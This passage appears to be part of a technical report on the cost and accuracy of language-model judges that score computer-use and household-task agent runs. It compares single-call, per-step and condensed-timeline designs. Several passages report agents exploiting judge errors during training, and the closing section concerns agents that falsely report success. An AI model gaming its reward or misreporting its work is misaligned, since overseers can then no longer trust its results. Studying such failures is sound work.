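TypeSafe AI does not disclose how Jev works, how large it is or what data it was trained on, but an ordinary language model can answer in a similar way. After processing the input, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the question asks for "Yes" or "No", a program can take those two probabilities and compute the score as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This requires the full prefill but almost no decoding. Fan and colleagues also reduce prefill by putting up to 24 questions in one request, so a fifty-step run needs three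 requests instead of fifty. They reduce it further by cutting long observations in the household tasks to 400 characters.

Much of the gap in the table comes from the price per token. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, list Jev at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens. At Jev's price, $0.73 per 1,000 items buys about 17,000 tokens per item and $0.06 buys about 1,400, so the low end of the range applies to very short records.

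Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the answer format on its own. They had six judges score every action in 462 runs of ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each judge saw the whole run and answered whether the action had helped. Some actions were milestones, which achieved part of the goal, and some were idle, which changed nothing. In a run with R milestones, a good judge should give them the R highest scores, and the miss rate is the share of milestones that fall outside that group. The miss rate for idle actions is calculated the same way, using the lowest scores.

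Five of the judges belong to two families, so readers can compare the cost of each with the cost of prompting its base model to write out a score. Perplexity AI fine-tuned Decider v1.2 from Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI built GPT Decisions on GPT-6 Luna.

| Judge | Cost relative to prompted base model | Milestones missed | Idle actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 1 | 49.6% | 80.8% |
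| Qwen3.8-27B, Yes/No probabilities | about 0.86 | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | 0.57 | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 1 | 54.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT Decisions | 0.72 | 50.2% | 61.1% |

The cheaper format was also more accurate here. Reading off probabilities instead of generating a score saved about 14%, and the dedicated decision models saved 28% and 43%. These savings are far smaller than in the comparison with Sonnet 5, where costs differed by factors of tens to hundreds. The prompted models had reasoning switched off and wrote only a short structured answer, so there was little output to save. The format alone would save more against a judge that reasons at length.

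A decision model doesn't explain its answer or reason before giving it. Fan and colleagues report no accuracy for either judge on the four benchmarks, so their comparison shows only what the scores cost. In the ALFWorld comparison, even the best of these five judges missed more than a third of the milestones, so its output is a weak basis for telling a developer what went wrong in a particular run.

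Scores can be less accurate when they are used to train an agent, because individual errors can average out over hundreds of thousands of steps. Fan and colleagues used Jev's scores as extra rewards while training a small model on ALFWorld, and its success rate rose from 66% to 90%. Scoring cost about $19 per training run and took less than 2% of the time. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, though, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches high. With the first version of the reward, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind.

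Liu and colleagues trained agents in a similar way but sent Jev a separate request for every action and included the whole run in each request. They paid $25 to $30 per training run on ALFWorld, with at most 30 actions per episode, compared with 50 for Fan and colleagues.

Developers with labelled logs can also train a scorer specifically to find the faulty step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *ASCon* (2026) both do this. *ASCon*, a lightweight model, averages 63.9% step accuracy across code, maths and agent tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier. They ran each log once through a small open model and fitted the classifier to the model's internal state at the end of every step. On the long Who&When logs, the classifiers found the right step in 18 to 29% of cases, while the same models found it in 0 to 11% when prompted. The method requires one prefill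 by a small model and no decoding, but it also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers do not usually offer.

### Giving the judge what the agent saw

Per-step judges also differ in how much of the run they see, which affects both the cost and the verdict. In one ALFWorld run, the agent put a mug in a cabinet before heating it, took it out again and went to the microwave. Jev gave the action of opening the microwave 0.20 when it saw only the run up to that point, and 0.76 when it saw the whole run. A preparatory action can look useless if the judge can't see the step it prepares for.

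Sending the whole run with every question takes about twice as many input tokens as sending only the steps so far. If the run comes first in the prompt and the question last, nearly all of that input can come from the cache.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the judge a narrower view in *Counsel*. At each step, the judge sees the conversation so far, the list of tools available to the agent, and the action the agent took. It sees no later steps and no verdicts on earlier ones. This suits a judge that has to work while the agent is still running, and the judge assesses whether the action was reasonable given what the agent knew. Finding the decisive error in Who&When is a different task because it depends on what happened afterwards.

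In this design the judge continues after finding an error, unlike in the step-by-step procedure of Zhang and colleagues, so on a 50-step run it reads the equivalent of 25.5 full logs instead of about five. The order of the prompt allows caching, which would make the design equivalent to the cached full-history judge of the imagined run, which costs 95% as much as the run itself.

Pisupati and colleagues applied the design to customer-service and data-science agents and had human experts check every step that a judge flagged. Of 1,131 flags, 555 were right about both the place and the reason, 289 were right only about the place, and 287 were false alarms. Checking only the flagged steps still took 20 to 30 minutes per run, and it means the figures don't include errors the judges missed.

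When the open model gpt-oss-120b did the job, 16% of its flags were false alarms at high reasoning effort and 41% at low effort. False alarms always waste a developer's time, but they do more harm when the procedure stops at the first flag. If the low-effort rate also held for first flags, about two in five of the searches that ended with a flag would end at a false alarm, and the procedure would look efficient because it used few tokens.

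## OSWorld-Pro: one call for the whole run, at six levels of reasoning

A judge can label every step of a run in a single call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of organising the calls in *OSWorld-Pro* and chose this one. They published its cost for three models at six levels of reasoning effort.

OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark from September 2026, tests computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. One of its 305 tasks asks for a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet with a bar chart, a report with a table drawn from that spreadsheet, and a slide deck that reuses the chart. The older benchmark OSWorld checks the final files, so an agent scores zero whether it fails at the start or just before the end. To distinguish early failures from late ones, Wang and colleagues split every task into subgoals that the agent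 must complete in order. The average task has 9.2 subgoals, and the business review has 13.

Human annotators then labelled one recorded run per task. The runs averaged 55.1 steps, and the longest had 149. For each step, the annotators noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether the environment made that subgoal feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. These four labels on each of about 16,800 steps make up the benchmark's 67,264 human labels. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and a reviewer labelled the same run independently before the two compared their work. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per run. The judge has to return the same four labels for every step.

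### From about 640 calls to one

Wang and colleagues began by making a separate call for every combination of step and subgoal. In each call, they gave the judge one screenshot, the agent's reasoning and action at that step, and one subgoal, and asked whether the step targeted that subgoal. If the judge said "yes", they made further calls to ask about feasibility, progress and completion. With 55 steps and 9.2 subgoals, the first question alone takes about 507 calls. If the judge said "yes" as often as the human annotators did, the follow-up questions would add about 135.

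The 507 opening calls can all run at the same time, so the labels arrive quickly, but each screenshot goes into nearly twelve calls. Under OpenAI's rules for counting image tokens, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot takes 60 × 34 × 1.2 = 2,448 tokens. With the accompanying text, the 640 or so calls use roughly 1.7 million input tokens per task. Prefix caching could avoid most of the repeated processing, since the screenshot comes first in the prompt. Even with caching, each call shows only a single step, so the judge has no record of which subgoals the agent has already worked on.

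The next version made one call per step. The prompt included all the subgoals, the judge's decisions on earlier steps, and the rule that the agent could only stay on its current subgoal or move to the next. Finding the targets this way takes 55 calls, each with one screenshot. Each call needs the previous answer, so the calls must run one after another. At five seconds per call, an average run would take four and a half minutes and the longest more than twelve. The published prompt covers only targets. If feasibility, progress and completion remain separate questions, the total rises to about 190 calls.

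Wang and colleagues noticed that this judge was largely reusing information from its earlier calls, so they combined the calls into one. The prompt contains the reasoning, action and screenshot of every step, followed by the list of subgoals, and the judge returns all four labels for every step in one structured answer. Over the 305 tasks, the input averaged 144,566 tokens, or about 2,620 per step. Screenshots account for about 93% of those tokens.

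The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, reads the entire run, with up to 100 screenshots, in a separate call for each rubric item. The table estimates what each judging arrangement would need for an average OSWorld-Pro task. Only the bottom row contains a measured token count.

| Arrangement | Calls | Must calls wait for each other? | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with each subgoal | about 640 | only follow-ups | about 1.7 million |
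| One call per step, with memory | 55, or 190 with follow-ups | yes | about 160,000, or 500,000 with follow-ups |
| Whole run once per subgoal, as in *MyPCBench* | 9 | no | about 1.3 million |
| Whole run once | 1 | – | 144,566 |

Input to GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest judge that Wang and colleagues tested, costs $4 per million tokens. At that price, reading would cost about $6.70 per task in the top row and $0.58 in the bottom row. *MyPCBench* limits the cost of its repeated reading by using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

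The single call uses only slightly less input than one call per step, unless the follow-up questions are asked separately. Its larger advantages are that it finishes sooner and shows the judge the whole run, so the judge can check in later screenshots whether a click worked. A per-step judge given the full history in every call would see all the earlier screenshots, but its input would cost 3.7 times as much as the single call's, even with caching.

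### The request that only one model family accepted

A single request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 MB. Wang and colleagues could send such requests only to the GPT-5.6 models. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the payload size, the number of images or the context window.

OpenAI accepts up to 512 MB and 1,500 images per request. Anthropic allows 600 images for most of its models, which would be enough for any run in the benchmark, but a 2025 version of its documentation gives a limit of 32 MB for a standard request. If 250 screenshots, one for each turn of the longest possible run, take up 500 MB, then 32 MB holds only 16.

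Shrinking the screenshots avoids a size limit. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, gave judges up to 300 screenshots in one request by scaling each down to 512 × 332 pixels. For open models with shorter context windows, they also merged four screenshots into one image. On GPT-5.5, a screenshot of that size uses 212 tokens, less than a tenth as many as a full-size one, so reading the screenshots from a median run of 121 steps costs about 13 cents. But small text may become illegible, and putting many screenshots in one call can itself lower accuracy.

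Lù and colleagues compared single-request judges with judges that open files and screenshots through tools, as a coding agent would. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successful runs and accuracy on failed runs, so guessing scores 50%. On their harder tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% with a single request and 80.9% with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, from 77.4% to 77.7%, and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

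Tools didn't make the judges cheap either. GPT-5.5 opened an average of only 12 screenshots per run, but it used 514,000 input tokens and cost $0.40 because, like any agent, it sent its history again with every call. Gemini used 1.4 million tokens and cost $0.62, for a gain of 0.3 points.

### What more reasoning cost, and what it improved

The table shows the single-call judge's results with each of the three GPT-5.6 models. The input is the same in every row. The step score is the average of four macro-F1 scores, one for each kind of label. For each answer, "yes" or "no", F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that answer that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The last column is the share of subgoals where the judge and the annotators agree on whether the agent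 completed the subgoal at any point in the run.

| Judge | Effort | Output tokens per task | Cost of 305 runs | Step score | Subgoals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | none | 2,069 | $188.99 | 74.8 | 83.8% |
| | low | 2,706 | $192.88 | 78.4 | 89.1% |
| | medium | 3,631 | $198.52 | 80.1 | 92.9% |
| | high | 4,900 | $206.26 | 81.5 | 93.7% |
| | xhigh | 7,072 | $219.51 | 82.0 | 93.9% |
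| | max | 12,004 | $249.60 | 82.0 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | none | 1,961 | $95.36 | 77.2 | 91.5% |
| | low | 2,609 | $97.74 | 75.6 | 89.1% |
| | medium | 2,925 | $98.89 | 76.2 | 89.6% |
| | high | 4,168 | $103.44 | 77.1 | 92.2% |
| | xhigh | 7,192 | $114.51 | 79.3 | 92.6% |
| | max | 18,266 | $155.04 | 80.9 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | none | 1,932 | $9.53 | 71.0 | 84.3% |
| | low | 2,309 | $9.66 | 70.6 | 88.5% |
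| | medium | 2,942 | $9.90 | 71.3 | 85.1% |
| | high | 6,713 | $11.28 | 72.9 | 84.0% |
| | xhigh | 11,736 | $13.11 | 74.5 | 87.3% |
| | max | 18,111 | $15.45 | 75.7 | 91.2% |

Human reviewers working independently scored 95.4 on the steps and 95.6% on the subgoals.

The token prices can be calculated from the differences between rows. Sol wrote 9,935 more tokens per task at maximum reasoning than with none, or 3.03 million more over 305 tasks, and the bill rose by $60.61. Output therefore cost $20 per million tokens. Subtracting the cost of output leaves $176.37 for 44.1 million input tokens, or $4 per million. The same calculation gives $2 for input and $12 for output for Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna. All six prices match OpenAI's price list.

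Sol's price was promotional, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page guaranteed it only until November 21, 2026. The earlier prices were $5 and $30, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. At those prices, the same judgments at maximum effort would cost $330.

Input is the largest part of the cost at every setting. Its share is 92 to 93% without reasoning and falls to 71% on Sol and 57% on Terra and Luna at maximum effort. At that level, Sol uses about 10,000 reasoning tokens per task, which cost 20 cents. If it judged each of 55 steps in a separate call with 2,000 reasoning tokens, the reasoning would cost $2.20.

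Most of Sol's improvement comes from raising reasoning effort from none to high, which adds 6.7 points to the step score for $17. Going from high to maximum adds 0.5 points for another $43, and repeated runs of the same judge differ by up to 0.6 points. The xhigh setting has the same step score as maximum and costs $30 less. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used Sol at maximum effort to grade the 14 agents they compared.

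The gain is also concentrated in the completion label. Sol's score for completion rose from 67.8 without reasoning to 94.3 at maximum effort, while its score for identifying the target rose only from 94.5 to 97.0. To mark completion correctly, the judge has to find the step at which the agent first achieved the subgoal, which means considering the steps around it as well.

Scores for judging feasibility fell between no reasoning and maximum effort, from 67.5 to 61.9 for Sol and from 65.2 to 62.0 for Terra, while Luna's was 58.9 at both settings. Human annotators considered the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases. Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and in only 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning made it more likely to judge that the agent could still achieve the subgoal. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether the agent failed or the task was impossible.

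A little reasoning can also be worse than none. Terra scored 77.2 without reasoning and 75.6 at low effort, and it did clearly better than its no-reasoning score only at the xhigh setting. On Luna the difference between no reasoning and low effort was only 0.4 points, and Sol improved at every setting up to xhigh. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small token budget cuts explicit reasoning short, whereas a model that answers directly doesn't depend on that reasoning.

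More reasoning can be better value than a larger model. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium and cost 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for a sixth of the price. It judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly, 2.9 points below Sol at maximum effort, which cost sixteen times as much. But Luna scored much lower on progress, at 52.8 compared with Sol's 74.7. It is therefore a reasonable choice for checking which subgoals an agent completed, but a poor one for finding steps that made no progress.

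### Reasoning effort in other judges

Other studies from 2026 mostly find smaller gains from extra reasoning for stronger models. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 computer-use runs as successes or failures. GPT-5.5 was right in 89.0% of cases at medium effort, 89.5% at high and 90.4% at xhigh, so going from medium to xhigh gave about 14 more correct verdicts. Switching on reasoning added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, while moving Claude Opus 4.6 from xhigh to maximum effort added 0.4.

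In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, the largest model, Sol, gained the most from no reasoning to maximum reasoning, 7.2 points compared with 3.7 for Terra and 4.7 for Luna. Much of Sol's gain is due to its poor completion labels without reasoning, which were worse than those of both smaller models. From medium to xhigh, Sol gained only 1.9 points, close to GPT-5.5's 1.4 points in *OSReward*.

The judges in *OSReward* also processed less. They read the text of every step but only the last five screenshots, and they returned one verdict for the run. GPT-5.5 cost about 4.5 cents per run. Adding screenshots, up to 16, didn't consistently improve performance, while leaving out the text of the steps lowered it by 7.2 points. But when Sun and colleagues applied the same method to runs from OSWorld, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps, because the last five screenshots weren't enough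 to confirm that the agent had finished everything.

More effort can also make a checker too lenient, as with Sol's feasibility labels. *VerifierBench* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. High effort improved the programs for coding tasks but worsened those that check the final state of an environment. On tool-call tasks in one of the two agent frameworks tested, the high-effort programs accepted 63 more correct runs than the low-effort ones. But they also wrongly accepted 128 runs that the low-effort programs had rejected, and rejected only three that the low-effort programs had wrongly accepted.

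Two studies of judges for ordinary text answers help explain when more reasoning is worth the expense. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found that the gain shrank as the models grew. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges to train other models. Judges with more reasoning effort agreed more often with a stronger reference judge. Models trained with a low-effort judge quickly earned high scores from it, but the reference judge's scores showed that they had learned to exploit their judge's weaknesses more than models trained with a medium-effort judge had. A few points of accuracy can therefore matter more in training, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, than in a comparison of finished runs.

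### A strong judge and a cheap agent

Using Sol as a judge at maximum effort costs $249.60 / 305 = $0.82 per task. The fourteen agents in OSWorld-Pro cost between $0.15 and $9.56 per task to run. The ratio of judging cost to run cost is only approximate, because the $0.82 comes from a different set of runs, the ones that humans labelled. Judging cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the last column adjusts for each agent's average number of steps, at 1.5 cents per step.

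| Agent | Steps per run | Cost of run | Judging at $0.82 | Adjusted for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.3 | $9.56 | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.0 | $3.36 | 24% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108.7 | $2.47 | 33% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.2 | $0.51 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 75.0 | $0.20 | 4.1 times | 5.6 times |

Judging a Luna run with Sol costs more than producing it, even though Sol reads the run only once. Sol's input price is 20 times Luna's, which outweighs the agent's re-reading. Luna is capable enough to be worth judging. It completed every feasible subgoal in 74.4% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for Sol, and cost about a nineteenth as much.

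This reversal is recent. OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80% on July 30, 2026. At the earlier prices of both models, a Luna run would have cost about $2.55 and judging it $1.08, or 42% as much. As cheap agents become able to do work that once required expensive ones, evaluators who keep a strong judge will spend a growing share of their money on judging.

When judge and agent are the same model, the ratio barely changes with model size. Before adjusting for steps, it is 9% for Sol and 10% for Terra and Luna. The formula for the imagined run gives 23% for a run of 55 steps, so these agents were relatively expensive. At Sol's current prices, its 39,595 output tokens account for only $0.79 of the $9.56, which leaves nearly $8.80 for input. With perfect caching, the input of a 53-step run with steps of this size would cost about $2. The agents apparently reused much less of their context than the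 imagined agent did, perhaps because the software around them changed or removed earlier screenshots. With perfect caching, the ratio would have been almost 30%.

Running all fourteen agents through the benchmark once cost about $12,800. Judging those runs with Sol at maximum effort adds about $3,500 at $0.82 per run, or $5,100 after adjusting for steps.

In calculating these costs, Wang and colleagues included caching for the agents but not for the judge, which is fair because a judge that reads each run once has nothing to reuse. They also priced every request at the rate for short inputs, but OpenAI's surcharge for prompts over 272,000 tokens also applies to Sol. At 2,620 tokens per step, a run exceeds that threshold after about 103 steps.

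An average Sonnet 5 run has 109 steps. With the surcharge, judging it would cost about $3.00 instead of $1.61, more than the $2.47 for the run itself. The surcharge has a larger effect on the cost of judging MiniMax M3, an open model that took 201 steps on average and often clicked in the wrong place. Its runs cost $1.04, and judging one of average length would cost about $5.50. Wasted steps add to the cost of judging as well as the cost of the run, and here the judging is billed at Sol's prices.

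An evaluator can reduce the cost of judging in several ways. Judging a Luna run has a step-adjusted cost of $0.89, while the run itself costs $0.51, so a discount for requests that can wait would have to reach about 43% to make the two equal. The newer GPT-6 Sol may also help, because OpenAI charges half as much for it as for GPT-5.6-Sol. The same number of tokens would cost $0.41 per task, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how well GPT-6 Sol judges. Luna at maximum effort judges a run for $0.05, a tenth of what a Luna run costs.

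## SeekJudge: condensing the run before judging it

OSWorld-Pro uses a single call in which the judge model reads every screenshot and gives the verdict, so the evaluator pays that model's price for all of them. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first has a small model turn the run into text. The judge reads the text and looks at individual screenshots only for details the text leaves out.

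### From screenshots to a timeline

SeekJudge judges computer-use agents. It has four parts, which Wan and colleagues also call agents. In the trained version, all four use the same 9-billion-parameter model.

For each step, the Condense agent compares the screenshots from before and after the action and writes a few lines about what changed. The Ground agent uses the earlier screenshot and the raw action, such as a click at coordinates (128, 453), to record which element the click hit. These entries form a text timeline of the run.

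The Seek agent reads the timeline and gives its judgment if the evidence is sufficient. Otherwise it selects a screenshot and sends a question about it to the Analyze agent, which sees only that question and that image. In a run that produced a sales report, for example, the timeline might record that a chart appeared, and Seek's question might be whether the chart covers all four quarters. Seek adds the answer to its context and decides again, for at most 8 rounds, each of which can include several questions.

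The judge gives each run seven scores from 0 to 100, including one for how much of the goal the agent completed. It also gives every step one of nine labels, such as "milestone" or "wrong action". A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one, and a threshold turns that into a pass or fail.

In the cost formula, n is the number of steps, V the tokens in a screenshot, ℓ the timeline text per step, q the number of questions, b the length of an answer and R the number of rounds. As before, p and c are the prices of output and cached input relative to fresh input. The formula omits fixed prompts and the final labels.

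| Agent | Reads | Cost in fresh input tokens | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condense and Ground | three screenshots per step | n(3V + pℓ) | length of the run |
| Seek | the timeline, once per round | nℓ(1 + c(R − 1)) | length and difficulty |
| Analyze | one screenshot per question | q(V + pb) | difficulty |

Length and difficulty are partly linked, because longer runs also lead to more questions, but the increase is slow. Wan and colleagues sorted runs into five groups by length, and even the longest group averaged only slightly more questions than the limit of 8 rounds.

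### Two earlier designs

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAJudge to reward agents during training. CUAJudge first lists what the task requires, then rates each screenshot in a separate call and keeps the relevant ones. In a final call, the model receives the requirements, the selected screenshots, the list of actions and a comparison of the first and last states, and must cite evidence for each requirement.

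Rating calls increase with the number of screenshots, so Xue and colleagues moved the rating stage from GPT-5-mini to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The cost of evaluating 107 training runs fell from $2.00 to $0.40. Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, rose from 65.6% to 70.3%.

In *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Selector chooses the steps that matter, called milestones. A Verifier checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after it, a Reviewer looks for gaps and can send the work back, and a Judge decides. The average run had 19.8 steps and 7.0 milestones, and judging it took 14.1 calls, 164,624 input tokens and 6,417 output tokens. That is about 8,300 input tokens per step, three times as many as in OSWorld-Pro's single call.

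Checking fewer steps also made OS-Themis more accurate. When Li and colleagues removed the Selector and had the Verifier check every step, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.3%. They attribute the drop to many small successes hiding the one failure that decided the outcome.

### How much fits in one request

Peak context is the size of the largest single request a judge makes, and it determines the longest run the judge can handle. For a run with 52 images, lines fitted to Wan and colleagues' measurements give a peak context of about 12,000 tokens for SeekJudge, 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge.

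Wan and colleagues extended these lines to a context window of 128,000 tokens and estimated that CUAJudge would fill it at about 90 images, OS-Themis at about 160 and SeekJudge at about 700. Nobody has tested SeekJudge on a run of 700 steps, and at that length the timeline might leave out too much or become hard to search.

Based on the lines, each further image adds roughly 1,260 tokens to CUAJudge's largest request, 740 to OS-Themis's and 180 to SeekJudge's. Even CUAJudge could fit about 700 images into a model with GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens. Condensing therefore helps most when the judge is a small model with a short context window.

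### The bill for 43 runs

Wan and colleagues compared costs on 43 runs that all four judges had processed. The fourth judge was Codex, running on GPT-5.5. They priced the small open models at a public hosting service's rate of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. CUAJudge's calls to GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 and $2.00 per million, respectively. For Codex, they used the API spending recorded for each run.

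SeekJudge cost the least at every run length, and its advantage grew with the number of images. Codex cost about a hundred times as much, which is plausible for a judge that investigates like an agent. On computer-use runs from *OSReward*, *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that three ordinary judges together used 33,000 to 35,000 tokens per run, while a verifier that explores on its own used 345,000 to 378,000.

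By the formula above, SeekJudge costs roughly 259,000 units, or about one cent, to judge a run of 50 steps. This assumes 1,250 tokens per screenshot, 180 tokens of timeline per step, and ten questions with 100-token answers. Condense and Ground make up 232,500 units, Seek 9,000 and Analyze 17,500. Writing the timeline accounts for nine tenths of the total, so a difficult case costs little more than an easy one.

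Condensing increases the amount of input, because Condense and Ground send most screenshots to the model three times, whereas a single call sends each one once. Sending the whole run to the same 9B model in one request of 80,000 tokens would cost about a third of a cent for input. SeekJudge is cheap because it uses a cheap model for all the reading. With GPT-5.6-Sol in all four roles, judging the same run would cost about a dollar, three times as much as a single call to that model.

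The caching rule also affects the comparison. Wan and colleagues don't count opening text that a request shares with an earlier request in the same case. For Seek and the Selector in OS-Themis, they count the input from only the longest request. Their server logs support this as a measure of computation, since each turn reused everything in the turn before. But a commercial provider would charge for cached input.

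This rule favours judges that reread the same context over several turns. If Seek read 12,000 tokens in each of 8 rounds, all charged at full price, the estimate would rise by about a third, to 1.4 cents. At a tenth of the full price, it would rise by only 3%. OS-Themis may save more, because its context is four times as large and its Selector can run up to six rounds. The discount doesn't apply to CUAJudge.

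SeekJudge would probably still be cheaper than CUAJudge if caching weren't free, because CUAJudge sends 80,000 tokens to GPT-5-mini, which costs 2 cents. But most of that difference comes from GPT-5-mini's price. If CUAJudge ran entirely on a small open model, its input would cost about 0.6 cents by the same estimate, which is less than SeekJudge's total.

One or two cents is little compared with the cost of a run by a commercial agent. The GPT-5.6-Luna runs in OSWorld-Pro had about 60 steps and larger screenshots. Judging one of those runs with SeekJudge would cost about 2 cents, or 4% of the cost of the run, whereas judging with GPT-5.6-Sol cost more than the run.

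The ratio is very different when the agent is also a small model. Wan and colleagues used SeekJudge to train agents with 7 and 8 billion parameters that kept only two screenshots of history. Such an agent reads two or three screenshots per step, while Condense and Ground read three, so judging takes about as much computation as running the agent, or somewhat more.

Condense and Ground don't depend on later steps, so they can process each step while the desktop carries out the agent's next action. Doing so cut the waiting time and other overhead per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds, but didn't reduce the number of tokens.

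### What the cheaper judge gets wrong

To measure accuracy, Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, which has 278 runs with human verdicts and a human label on every step. In the table, recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and F1 combines precision and recall. The accuracy column is calculated from the other figures. The human expert's results imply that about 52% of the runs succeeded.

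| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 81% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 79% |
| SeekJudge, trained 9B model | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 71% |
| SeekJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 59% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 78.6 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 71% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3 | 51.5 | 59.8 | 64% |

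The 9B system's F1 is less than four points below that of a judge that costs about a hundred times as much. But F1 favors lenient judges here. A judge that accepted every run would score about 69, slightly more than CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. SeekJudge is about eight points less accurate than Codex and as accurate as CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. Nearly a third of the runs SeekJudge accepts are failures, compared with an eighth for Codex.

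SeekJudge does better on AgentRewardBench, an older set of web runs, where its F1 is 76.6, compared with 62.6 for CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. Wan and colleagues deliberately made CUAStepBench hard by keeping runs where the larger models that produced SeekJudge's training data were uncertain of the outcome.

SeekJudge's step labels are less useful to a developer who wants to know where a run went wrong. The trained model found 33% of the faulty steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were faulty. A version with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Seek and Gemini 3.0 Flash as Analyze found 43%. With those two models, the rounds of questions raised F1 on faulty steps by 7.0 points but F1 on whole runs by only 2.3. An evaluator who needs only a pass or fail could therefore skip the questions with little loss in F1, but would also save little money.

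The cent-per-run figure also excludes the cost of training the 9B model. Wan and colleagues first ran the whole procedure with larger models on about 11,000 runs to produce training examples, then trained the 9B model for 41 hours on eight GPUs. That expense would hardly be worthwhile for a few hundred verdicts.

Agents in training exploited CUAJudge's mistakes much more than SeekJudge's. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B agents with each judge and compared its verdicts with OSWorld's checks. With CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the checks. With SeekJudge, the two figures were 13.7 and 9.5.

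### Extra screenshots can mislead a judge

Wan and colleagues also tested whether a judge reads a screenshot less reliably when others accompany it. They used CUAJudge on Qwen3-VL-8B to judge 123 runs from CUAStepBench whose outcome is clear from one screenshot. They always gave the judge that screenshot, then added either more screenshots from the same run or noise images with the same number of tokens.

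Adding more screenshots from the run lowered F1 from 68 to 61. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to 8 images and then rose, so the content of the extra screenshots distracted the judge, not the added length. The judge also became more lenient, with precision falling from 56% to 45% and recall rising slightly.

A larger context window may therefore not be enough for single-call judging, because a run can fit easily and still contain many screens that look like success. Reading one or two images at a time avoids presenting all of these screens together, which supports SeekJudge's design even where it uses more tokens than a single call.

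However, the experiment used only one judge, which has 8 billion parameters. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 94% of subgoals correctly while reading about 55 screenshots at once. The choice of runs also matters, because when one screenshot is enough to judge a run, the others can only distract the judge, but judging a task with several parts may require evidence from many screenshots.

### Condensing once for several questions

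Condensing a run can also save tokens if the evaluator has more than one question about it. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests this on text records of agents that had to follow a set of policies. One model writes a summary of each run, called a ledger, and another checks the ledger against one policy at a time.

| Policies checked | With a ledger | Rereading the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,556 tokens | 30,051 tokens |
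| 2 | 37,053 | 60,125 |
| 4 | 39,970 | 120,198 |
| 8 | 45,828 | 240,369 |

For a single check, the ledger costs more, because a model has to read the full run to write it. With two or more checks, it costs less. These figures assume no caching. If every check after the first read the full run from a cache at a tenth of the price, eight checks would cost about as much as 51,000 uncached tokens, and most of the ledger's advantage would disappear.

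### Reading only the end

A simpler way to shorten the judge's input is to cut off the beginning of the run. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *MCAIR*, while looking for agents that falsely report success. In some of their tasks, a required file was missing or a tool was broken, so an honest agent had to say it could not do what the user asked.

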